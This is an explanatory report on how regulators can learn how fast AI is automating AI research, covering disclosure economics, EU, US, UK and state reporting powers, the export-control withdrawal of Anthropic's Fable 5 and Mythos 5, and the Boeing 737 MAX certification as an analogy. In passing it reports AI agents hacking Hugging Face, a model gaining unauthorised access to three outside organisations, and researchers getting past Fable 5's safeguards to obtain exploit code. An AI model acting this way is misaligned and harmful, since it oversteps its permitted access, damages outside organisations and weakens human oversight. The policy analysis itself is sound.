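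### Why a company might ask for regulation

A company could ask for limits because it is sincerely worried, because it wants to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone, or because the limits would help its business. Much of the evidence fits more than one of these motives.

Commercial interests may shape how developers respond to what they see. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that when Amodei proposed to slow the AI race, Anthropic was winning it, preparing to sell shares, and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that even a chief executive who is sincerely worried should not decide how the industry is policed. Companies that expect new rules also have a strong incentive to propose their own first. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that at the time of the November essay,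 Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress, after an election in which voters showed they were unhappy about AI.

Anthropic wrote a draft bill that was leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger in some ways than a rival proposal, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Any company that operates nationally would prefer one set of rules to fifty, so the override is not proof of bad faith. But it does show that a company's call for regulation can include a request to remove other regulation.

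However, the employee statement was also signed by staff at rival companies, who have no interest in protecting Anthropic's lead. Anthropic also gave METR access to sensitive data, and METR then publicly questioned Anthropic's threshold. The wish to escape a race seems to explain the most. Anthropic has acted alone on measures that hardly slow it down, and has asked for laws or agreements to cover those that would. But a company that only wanted to look responsible while protecting its lead would do much the same.

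A proposed law is better judged by its details than by the motives of whoever proposes it. A speed limit that capped every company's rate of improvement equally would slow Anthropic but also protect its lead, because no one would be allowed to go faster and catch up. A cap on how capable any model may be would shrink that lead, because the leader would reach the cap first and have to wait. Either limit would also need someone outside the company to measure how fast it is going. Yet White refused the Commons committee's request for evidence of Anthropic's speed, partly because the evidence could help other developers go faster. In the refusal, White cited Amodei's proposed speed limit as a sign that the company takes the problem seriously. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the missing outside measurement if they were free to report their results to a regulator.

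### Reasons to exaggerate

Developers have reasons to play acceleration up as well as down. If recursive self-improvement is central to a company's business plan, signs of it are good news for anyone buying the shares. They may also attract researchers who want to work where progress is fastest, and they make the company harder for governments to ignore. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype for talking about the risks. The same disclosure can both promote a company and warn investors. 杨 observes that, in its prospectus, Anthropic supports its claim to a technical advantage while telling investors that faster research may bring safety constraints and delay its products.

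METR's estimate of the overall pace was close to the figure in the private Risk Report, which suggests that Anthropic was not exaggerating much, at least in this case. METR also does not seem to have been aiming for a high estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its team had not expected substantial acceleration and was surprised to find it. However, METR used evidence that Anthropic had agreed to share, so its check was not fully independent.

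Developers face pressure both to overstate and to understate their figures, so a regulator can't correct the figures by always adjusting them in the same direction. Which way a company is likely to slant them depends on whom it is addressing and what it wants from that audience. Officials can at least compare what a company tells investors with what it tells safety bodies about the same months, and ask it to explain any difference.

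## How much a self-report can tell a regulator

A regulator can learn something from a developer's figures even if it knows the developer may slant them. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly between sellers and buyers or managers and investors. In their models, how much the less informed party can learn depends heavily on whether anyone can check the other party's report.

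### Why silence can be bad news

Some evidence is easy to withhold but hard to fake, such as the original records of how a company used its computing power. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, analyzed this kind of evidence using the example of a seller of boxed apples, who can stay silent about the number in a box but cannot lie about it. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", they should assume exactly six, because a seller with more would have gained by saying so. Being vague gains the seller nothing, so the seller discloses the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, set out the argument as a game and gave a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator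 as one example.

A developer usually wants its regulator to think that AI is speeding up its research only a little. Suppose the research is equally likely to be going 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3 times as fast as it would without AI. If developers always kept quiet, the regulator would assume the average, 2, so a developer at 1 or 1.5 would benefit from showing its evidence. Once those developers disclose, the regulator can infer that a silent developer is at 2, 2.5 or 3. These average 2.5, so a developer at 2 discloses as well. That raises the average for silent developers to 2.75, and a developer at 2.5 discloses too. Only a developer at 3 has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the regulator can infer from silence that the figure is 3. Economists call this unravelling.

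The same reasoning applies to vague figures, such as the "below 2" in Anthropic's public August report. A reader who followed Grossman's argument would have taken this to mean barely below 2, since a company at 1.2 could have reassured everyone by saying so. That reader would have been right, according to the company's private estimate, but perhaps by luck, because a company may also have good reasons to withhold a reassuring figure.

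### Innocent reasons for silence

One such reason is that disclosure can hurt the developer. According to lecture slides from Duke University (2025), silence may then mean that the news was good, but not good enough to outweigh the harm of disclosing it. Suppose that rivals would learn something from the figure, and that this would hurt the developer as much as a rise of 0.6 in the regulator's estimate. Developers at 1 and 1.5 still disclose. A developer at 2 does not, because the regulator takes silence to mean 2.5, and disclosing would lower that estimate by only 0.5. Developers anywhere from 2 to 3 now stay silent.

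Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it refused to send the Commons committee METR's unredacted assessment. The chair then requested a confidential copy, which would be much less of a risk to the company because its rivals would see the text only if it leaked. If Anthropic refuses that request too, the committee will learn more from the second refusal than from the first.

Managers also hold back information that would cost them nothing to release. One explanation, from Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), is that outsiders may not know whether the managers have the information. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) write that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or knows something bad. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour, only some managers disclose.

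Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer never measured its speed-up, and that disclosure is free again. Developers that measured 1, 1.5 or 2 disclose, and those that measured 2.5 or 3 withhold their figures. The regulator can't tell the developers withholding a figure from those that have none, so it has to average the two groups, which gives about 2.2. A developer at 3 therefore seems much slower than it is. If the regulator were 90% sure that the developer had measured, only a developer at 3 would withhold its figure, and the regulator would estimate the speed-up of a developer that reported nothing at about 2.6.

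A redacted figure and a missing one should worry a regulator for different reasons. A visible redaction proves that the evidence exists, so the main innocent explanation for withholding it is the downside of disclosure. When a figure is missing, the developer may not have it. A rule requiring every developer to take certain measurements would remove that excuse, even if publishing the results stayed voluntary.

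Unravelling also requires that outsiders can tell when something is missing. Milgrom notes that the buyer in the model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". No regulator can do that with a developer that holds millions of logs. Milgrom then considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This buyer isn't fooled but learns less than from the full set. A regulator with a small staff would do better to choose the measurements itself than to let the developer choose them.

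A regulator can infer bad news from a firm's silence only if everyone also agrees on which news is bad. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes non-disclosure as the safe choice for a firm unsure what its audience wants. A developer about to sell shares might keep quiet about a high figure to avoid alarming officials, or about a low one to avoid disappointing investors.

### Claims that nobody can check

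A speed-up factor is a judgement built from many records, so a regulator often cannot prove it right or wrong. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses claims of this kind, which economists call cheap talk because people can make them without direct penalty and nobody can verify them. In the paper's model, the informed party makes a claim, and the other party then chooses an action that affects them both.

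Suppose the true level of acceleration is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants a response equal to the level, where 0 means doing nothing and 1 means the strictest measures available. The developer wants a response 0.1 lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants.

The developer cannot credibly report an exact number. If the regulator believed every report, a developer at 0.6 would report 0.5. A regulator who expected this would add 0.1 to every report, so the developer would report 0.4, and so on.

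A rougher report can work. Let the developer say only whether the level is above or below some cutoff, *c*. The regulator responds with the middle of the range it has heard, which is *c*/2 for "below" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "above". For both reports to be believable, a developer exactly at the cutoff must not care which one it makes. Its ideal response, *c* − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the regulator's two responses. The halfway point is *c*/2 + 0.25, so

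*c* − 0.1 = *c*/2 + 0.25, which gives *c* = 0.7.

If a developer reports "below 0.7", the regulator responds with 0.35, and if it reports "above 0.7", the regulator responds with 0.85. A developer at 0.75 would like a response of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it admits to being above the cutoff. A developer at 0.65 would like 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so it reports "below".

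No finer report is believable. A condition in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* notes (2024) implies that each band of levels must be wider than the band above it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. With three bands, the lower two would have to be 0.4 and 0.8 wider than the top one, and those differences alone add up to more than the whole range. With two bands and a bias of *b*, the cutoff is 0.5 + 2*b*, which reaches 1 when the bias is 0.25. At that bias or above, the developer would report "below" whatever it knew, so its reports would carry no information.

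| Developer's bias | Most informative believable report | Regulator's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact level | 0 |
| 0.05 | Below 0.53, from 0.53 to 0.87, or above 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | Below or above 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | None | 0.29 |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared miss. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof behind the general result, but the theorem itself is correct.)

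These best outcomes are not guaranteed. If the regulator ignores everything the developer reports, the developer has no reason to make its reports informative, and neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone.

A regulator learns more from an admission than from a reassurance. With a bias of 0.1, "above 0.7" narrows the level to a range 0.3 wide, while "below 0.7" leaves a range 0.7 wide. By this logic, Anthropic's admission in November that it had met its threshold deserved more weight than its reassuring figure in August. But Anthropic made the admission to investors, who may have welcomed it. Crawford and Sobel assume that the listener knows the direction of the speaker's bias, and a regulator of AI companies often doesn't.

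A developer also loses when nobody can believe its reports. With a bias of 0.1, its average squared miss is about 0.041. If it could prove every figure, that would fall to 0.01, because the regulator would no longer overreact to low levels. An honest company therefore has a selfish reason to let outsiders check its work, which may be part of why Anthropic gave METR access.

The size of the bias is unknown for any real developer, and for some decisions it may be far above 0.25. A company that opposes a pause whatever the evidence will always make the claim most likely to prevent one, so its word on that question is useless, however good its data. It might still be believable on other questions. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take one and doesn't care which. The buyer learns nothing if the seller praises both, but the seller can credibly say which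 is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a developer that wants less regulation overall might tell the truth about whether automated research or weak security is its bigger problem, provided it minds regulation of the two about equally.

### Checking and penalties

Most real claims fall somewhere between a sealed box of apples and pure talk, because a liar runs some risk of being found out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. A regulator can create such a cost with audits and fines. These deter a false report only if

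chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false report.

Suppose a false report would save a developer $500 million by avoiding a restriction on its research. The regulator audits one report in five, and its auditors recognise half of the false reports they examine, so the chance of detection is 10%. The penalty must then exceed $5 billion to make lying unprofitable. If the law caps it at $1 billion, the expected penalty is only $100 million, and the developer gains an average of $400 million by lying. Even auditing every report would only raise the chance of detection to 50%, making the expected penalty equal to the gain, so the regulator would also need auditors who are better at recognising false reports.

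Mistakes by the auditors weaken deterrence further. If auditors wrongly penalise an honest developer 4% of the time, lying raises the chance of a penalty by only six percentage points, from 4% to 10%. The penalty would then have to exceed about $8.3 billion to deter lying.

Penalties for false reports are hard to apply to estimates of how much AI speeds up research, because honest estimates can differ widely. If the data support any speedup from 1.5 to 2.5 times, no one could prove that a developer who reports 1.6 is lying. A very large fine might only persuade companies to stop giving estimates. Penalties are better suited to narrower facts, such as how much computing power a project used or whether someone deleted a log. Even then, a company that expects automated research to put it far ahead of its rivals may not be deterred much by a fine that arrives two years later.

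Grossman suggests another way to attach consequences to a claim that nobody can verify directly. Car buyers cannot easily check how well a car was built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so the manufacturer can back its claims with a warranty. If the warranty offers less than full cover, buyers should assume the worst about the car's quality. A developer could similarly agree to restrictions that take effect automatically if its models improve faster than its reports implied, and a company that knew its research was accelerating would have more to lose by making that promise.

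But in Grossman's model the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas AI models can improve quickly for reasons other than the automation of AI research, as they did when reasoning models arrived. A developer could also avoid triggering the restrictions by deploying its best models only internally, where public tests cannot measure them.

### Formal and real authority

In the models so far, the regulator keeps the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, asked how much that right matters when someone else has the information. They call it formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over what gets decided.

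In their model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into learning which of several projects is good. If the superior finds out, they pick the project they like best. Otherwise, they usually approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and the two share enough interests. If neither finds out, no project goes ahead.

Suppose a regulator has a 20% chance of working out the right response for itself, and a developer has a 90% chance. The regulator signs every decision, but it makes its own choice only 20% of the time. It approves the developer's proposal 72% of the time (80% × 90%), and in the other 8% neither knows what to do. The US aviation authority, which relied on Boeing's employees for much of its checking, was in a similar position.

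The result depends on what happens when the regulator does nothing. If a developer may continue its research unless someone stops it, the remaining 8% also goes in the developer's favor, for a total of 80%. If the developer needed permission first, an uninformed regulator could withhold approval until it understood more. That could block useful and harmless work, but the developer, which has the evidence, would have to explain it.

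Hiring experts would give the regulator more real authority. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into learning. A developer might likewise measure less if its measurements mostly helped the regulator restrict it. This is probably a smaller problem in AI than in the model, because developers need many of the same measurements for their own research.

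Keeping the final decision can also improve what the informed party learns. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016) compares an expert who makes the decision with one who advises a decision-maker. The expert who decides gathers only information that serves their own interests, while the adviser also gathers information that matters to the decision-maker, because doing so reduces the conflict between their interests when the adviser gives advice. So even a regulator that usually follows the developer's advice may benefit from keeping the right to reject it.

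### When the developer is unsure too

Crawford and Sobel assume that the informed party knows the truth. Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine their evidence, so a regulator can receive an honest report that is wrong. Suppose, in the case with a bias of 0.1, that the developer has only an estimate of the level, typically off by 0.15. The regulator's typical error then rises from 0.18 to 0.23. Perfect honesty would reduce it only to 0.15, and reducing it further would require better measurement.

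Uncertainty also makes claims of ignorance harder to dismiss, because many of them are true. And a developer can decide how much to find out. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, adds this choice to Crawford and Sobel's model and finds that people do not gather information they would only withhold. If a developer behaved this way, a regulator looking for hidden evidence would find none.

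Reputation may do less to keep companies honest here than elsewhere. Grossman assumed that the seller would never meet the buyer again, to make conditions as favorable to dishonesty as possible. Developers deal with the same officials for years, so being caught in a lie could hurt them later. But a lie damages a company's reputation only if it is discovered, and even years later it may be unclear how much of the company's progress was due to AI.

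A regulator can avoid some of these problems by asking for records instead of conclusions. Auditors can compare computing-power records, experiment counts and samples of agent logs with the company's systems, whereas nobody can check a speed-up factor that the company simply states. If the regulator specifies the measurements before anyone knows the results, the developer also has less chance to choose flattering ones or to claim that it never took them. The regulator would still need a legal right to demand the data and people who can interpret it.

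## What governments may demand to know, and what they can do

As of early December 2026, no law in the European Union, the United States or Britain specifically requires a developer to report how much AI is speeding up its research. Some laws require reports about related risks, and the EU can demand much more than developers routinely send.

| Authority | What must developers report? | Does the duty cover models used only internally? | What can the authority do with the answer? |
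|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | That they are building one of the most advanced models, how they manage its risks, serious incidents, and whatever else the Commission requests to check compliance | Probably, but this is untested, and detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market | Evaluate the model, order changes, restrict or withdraw it in the EU, and fine the developer |
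| US federal government | Nothing specific to AI, but companies selling shares to the public must disclose what matters to investors | Securities law can; voluntary pre-release access does not | Punish misleading disclosure; block foreign access through export controls |
| California | Safety policies, new releases, serious incidents, and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Yes, but with an undefined threshold for some duties | Pass reports to other authorities and seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
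| New York (from January 2027) | Much the same as California, plus registration | Yes, for models with a link to New York | Much the same, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to AI | No | Test the models that companies volunteer, and publish findings |

### The EU's powers and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how its powers escalate. The office can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can then order the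 developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

The office could therefore ask how a developer divides its computing power, if this is relevant to whether the developer is meeting its duties. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical dialogues as the preferred tool, with formal powers in reserve. Christoph also notes that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small and few independent experts are qualified to evaluate those models.

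The office's first test came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July and a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report from October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

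Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and an agent that escapes during a test has arguably not reached either point. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that agents inside real companies' systems were in such conditions, although nobody had planned a real-world test.

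The Commission has a better argument when a model does research inside a company every day. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that under the act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use". A separate exemption covers systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think it should not cover the development of commercial models.

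The act covers general-purpose models only once they are "placed on the market". Recital 97, one of the act's explanatory passages, treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. An internal research agent, with its tools and its access to the company's computers, would seem to qualify. Under the recital, some purely internal processes are exempt, but models with systemic risk, the act's term for the most dangerous category, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

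Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but do not themselves create duties, so a developer could contest this reading. Kwon and Casper are also writing about internal use within the EU, and much of the research that matters takes place in California. Still, even if the Commission lost the argument about escaped test agents, it could keep its authority over models that companies use for everyday research.

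### Three gaps in the rules for internal deployment

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with the laws of California and New York and with a bill in the US Congress. They found three gaps that could let internal deployment escape oversight: unclear scope, static compliance and information asymmetry.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave unclear how far they cover a developer's internal use of its models. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers owe a public report on a new model only when they release it. Large developers must also explain how they assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff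 who use the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work.

The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a wider gap. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and even the model on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deployment, defined as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that never released its model.

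Static compliance means checking a model at fixed points even though it keeps changing. Customers expect a released product to stay fairly stable, but a company can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools or copy it into several specialised versions. California and New York require a summary of internal risks every quarter. Anthropic estimates that Claude led under 1% of its research in February and 26% in August, so the whole rise would fit within the six months spanned by three consecutive quarterly reports.

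The EU instead requires developers of the riskiest models to update their reports when capabilities change materially, which suits fast-changing models better. But the developer decides which changes are material. Suppose it ignores any improvement of 5% or less. Ten successive 5% improvements would make the model about 63% better without triggering a new report.

Regulators know only what developers tell them about internal models, because customers, academics and rivals can examine only released ones. The quarterly summaries in California and New York are confidential, which should make developers more willing to be frank, but they contain conclusions without the underlying data, and neither law provides for anyone to verify them. The summaries also concern the risk of catastrophe, so a developer could honestly report a low risk and leave out that its research was going twice as fast. In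 the EU, developers must submit detailed reports on models they place on the market, but for internal models, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. A regulator may need to know a model's capabilities and training compute to show that the law applies, but it may have no right to that information until it has shown this. New York's law reduces the problem by making large developers register. Regulators already know who Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, so the harder problem is learning which models these companies are running internally and what those models do. Even the power to demand any document is of limited use here, because officials may not know which documents exist.

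The state penalties are also too small to deter a false report that would save a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption would cover most estimates of how much AI speeds up research. The reports may be more useful to other authorities. California can pass them to its legislature or to the federal government, which has no comparable reporting law.

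### Britain's reliance on consent

Britain has more experience testing frontier models than most countries, but no law entitles it to test them, so its AI Security Institute needs companies' agreement. Anthropic let the institute test the safeguards on Fable 5 before the model's launch in June, and was free to decline a later request in September. The institute can publish what it finds, but it cannot make a company delay a release or hand over internal records.

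Parliament's powers to demand information are hard to enforce. Commons committees can formally order people to appear and to produce documents, but the House last fined anyone in 1666, and its orders have no force abroad. The committee that wants METR's unredacted assessment of Anthropic can embarrass the company if it refuses again, but the committee has no practical way to force an American company to send a document held in California.

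### How the US government withdrew two models in a day

In June 2026, the US government set up a voluntary system for examining new models. Ten days later, it used compulsory powers against one of the companies the system was meant for.

The president's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the president could not have imposed licensing anyway without citing a law that allowed it.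 Six companies later agreed to hire outside auditors under a White House accord, which is also voluntary.

This framework would reveal little about AI research automation. It tests for hacking ability, and the 30 days of access come before a planned release, so a developer that kept a model for its own research would never reach that stage.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the release several times in advance and that officials had not objected. The article also reports that on the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials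 about a way its researchers had found to get past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take down both versions because of a national security threat they did not describe. The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

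The order, signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. This included foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters usually concern named buyers, such as Chinese companies trying to obtain chips. This one covered every foreigner in the world. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce also appeared to be treating an AI model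 itself as a controlled technology for the first time, and it counted remote use of the model as an export. In its published opinions, Commerce had long taken the opposite view of cloud software. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

### What evidence the government had

The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards.

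Amazon's report is the only evidence publicly known to have prompted the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it described Amazon's researchers getting Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

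This account comes mostly from Anthropic and an expert it chose to consult. Officials told Axios that Mythos had set a new bar for national security threats, and a source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. Officials may also have had classified evidence, or learned something from the other companies that called. But the government did not publish the order or its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it overreacted.

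The dispute ended quickly. On 26 June, Commerce allowed selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations the government had approved (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). Commerce may have lifted the controls because the filter worked, because of Anthropic's promises, or because the original concern had been exaggerated.

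The federal government can remove a model from use about a day after first hearing of a problem, and the public may never learn on what basis. In December, the EU was still reading companies' replies about incidents from the summer. Its process is slower, but a published law sets out the powers it relies on.

The June case is less encouraging as a guide to research acceleration. The warning concerned hacking, and it came from Amazon, which could test the model because Anthropic had released it. If Anthropic had kept the model for its own research, Amazon could not have tested it. The order did affect internal deployment, because it cut off foreign employees who needed the models for their work. But their American colleagues could carry on with the same research, so the order restricted people by nationality rather than by the risk of their work.

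The order probably also made later requests harder to refuse. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July it had approval for a wide launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. Agencies reportedly finished the framework in August, but in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that they had not published it and that no outsiders knew which models it covered. The government may therefore be learning more from developers than any law entitles it to know. If so, neither Congress nor the public can easily judge whether it is asking about the right things.

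### What companies must tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. If the prospectus misstates something important, or omits a fact needed to stop it from being misleading, investors who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care, and wilful lies can be crimes. Directors and banks therefore have their own reasons to question what managers want to write about AI research automation. Damages can be as large as investors' losses, which in a big share sale could be thousands of times California's maximum fine.

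SEC staff can also question a draft and ask for changes before the sale goes ahead. American courts have let investors sue companies whose warnings described a danger as hypothetical when it had already happened. Anthropic therefore had good reason to update its November warning once it concluded that it had met its acceleration threshold.

But securities law protects people who buy shares, and a company has to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. Crossing the threshold plainly matters to Anthropic's investors, because automated research is central to its plans. The same event at Google DeepMind might matter much less to shareholders in Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising. A risk that would fall mainly on the public might not count as important to investors.

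Companies that have not offered shares to the public do not file a prospectus. Publicly traded companies must publish regular reports, but they have no general duty to reveal everything important as it happens. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court decided that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading. The SEC can penalise a company for misleading investors about how fast its research is going, but it cannot make the company slow down.

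## Aircraft certification: how the FAA relied on Boeing's employees

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has powers that most AI regulators lack. No American airliner may enter service until the agency approves its design, and the agency can ground a whole fleet if it later finds a danger. In March 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly forced the plane's nose down.

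Boeing had evidence of the danger before the approval, and most of it never reached the officials who needed it. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA. But its main findings about delegation match those of government auditors and an expert review that the FAA commissioned.

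### Why the FAA delegates, and to whom

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate part of its checking to a manufacturer's employees, because the agency has too few engineers to check an airliner alone and the people who designed it usually know it best. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

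The current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005. Under it, the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of employees who act on the agency's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, called authorised representatives. For each delegated task, Boeing had to show that a particular part of the design met the rules, and a representative decided whether it did. The FAA kept the remaining tasks, reviewed the representatives' work according to risk, and issued the type certificate, which approves the design. The system was meant to leave familiar, low-risk items to the company so that the FAA's own engineers could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety.

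Boeing employed and supervised its representatives. Before ODA, the FAA had appointed representatives individually, and each dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing chose them with little FAA involvement, and Boeing managers and advisers stood between them and the agency's experts. This spared the FAA many routine enquiries, but it also meant that representatives usually took their concerns to a Boeing colleague. One engineer who had worked under both systems thought ODA had removed a check on representatives' decisions. Under the old system, the engineer told *The Seattle Times*, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would.

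The FAA office that oversaw all this had about 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, about one for every 60 representatives, and six of those engineers were senior. They covered five families of Boeing aircraft and also did certification work themselves.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, just under a third. By November 2016, four months before the approval, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. These included the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered the software involved in the crashes, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA had at first kept control of the safety documents on that software. Delegating them was safe only if the software was low-risk, and the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it whether it was.

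### What Boeing knew about MCAS

The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was meant to correct a problem with the MAX's engines. They were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. When a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without a command from the pilots, most of whom did not know it existed. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

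In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a failure within four seconds. One slow response is weak evidence about pilots in general, but it was a good reason to test more of them. The result appears in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that they or anyone else at Boeing had told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

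In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to call it an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, when dealing with anyone outside the company, and a representative agreed. Boeing later told the committee that the team had chosen to keep the name MCAS, but the same record shows that the name was for internal use.

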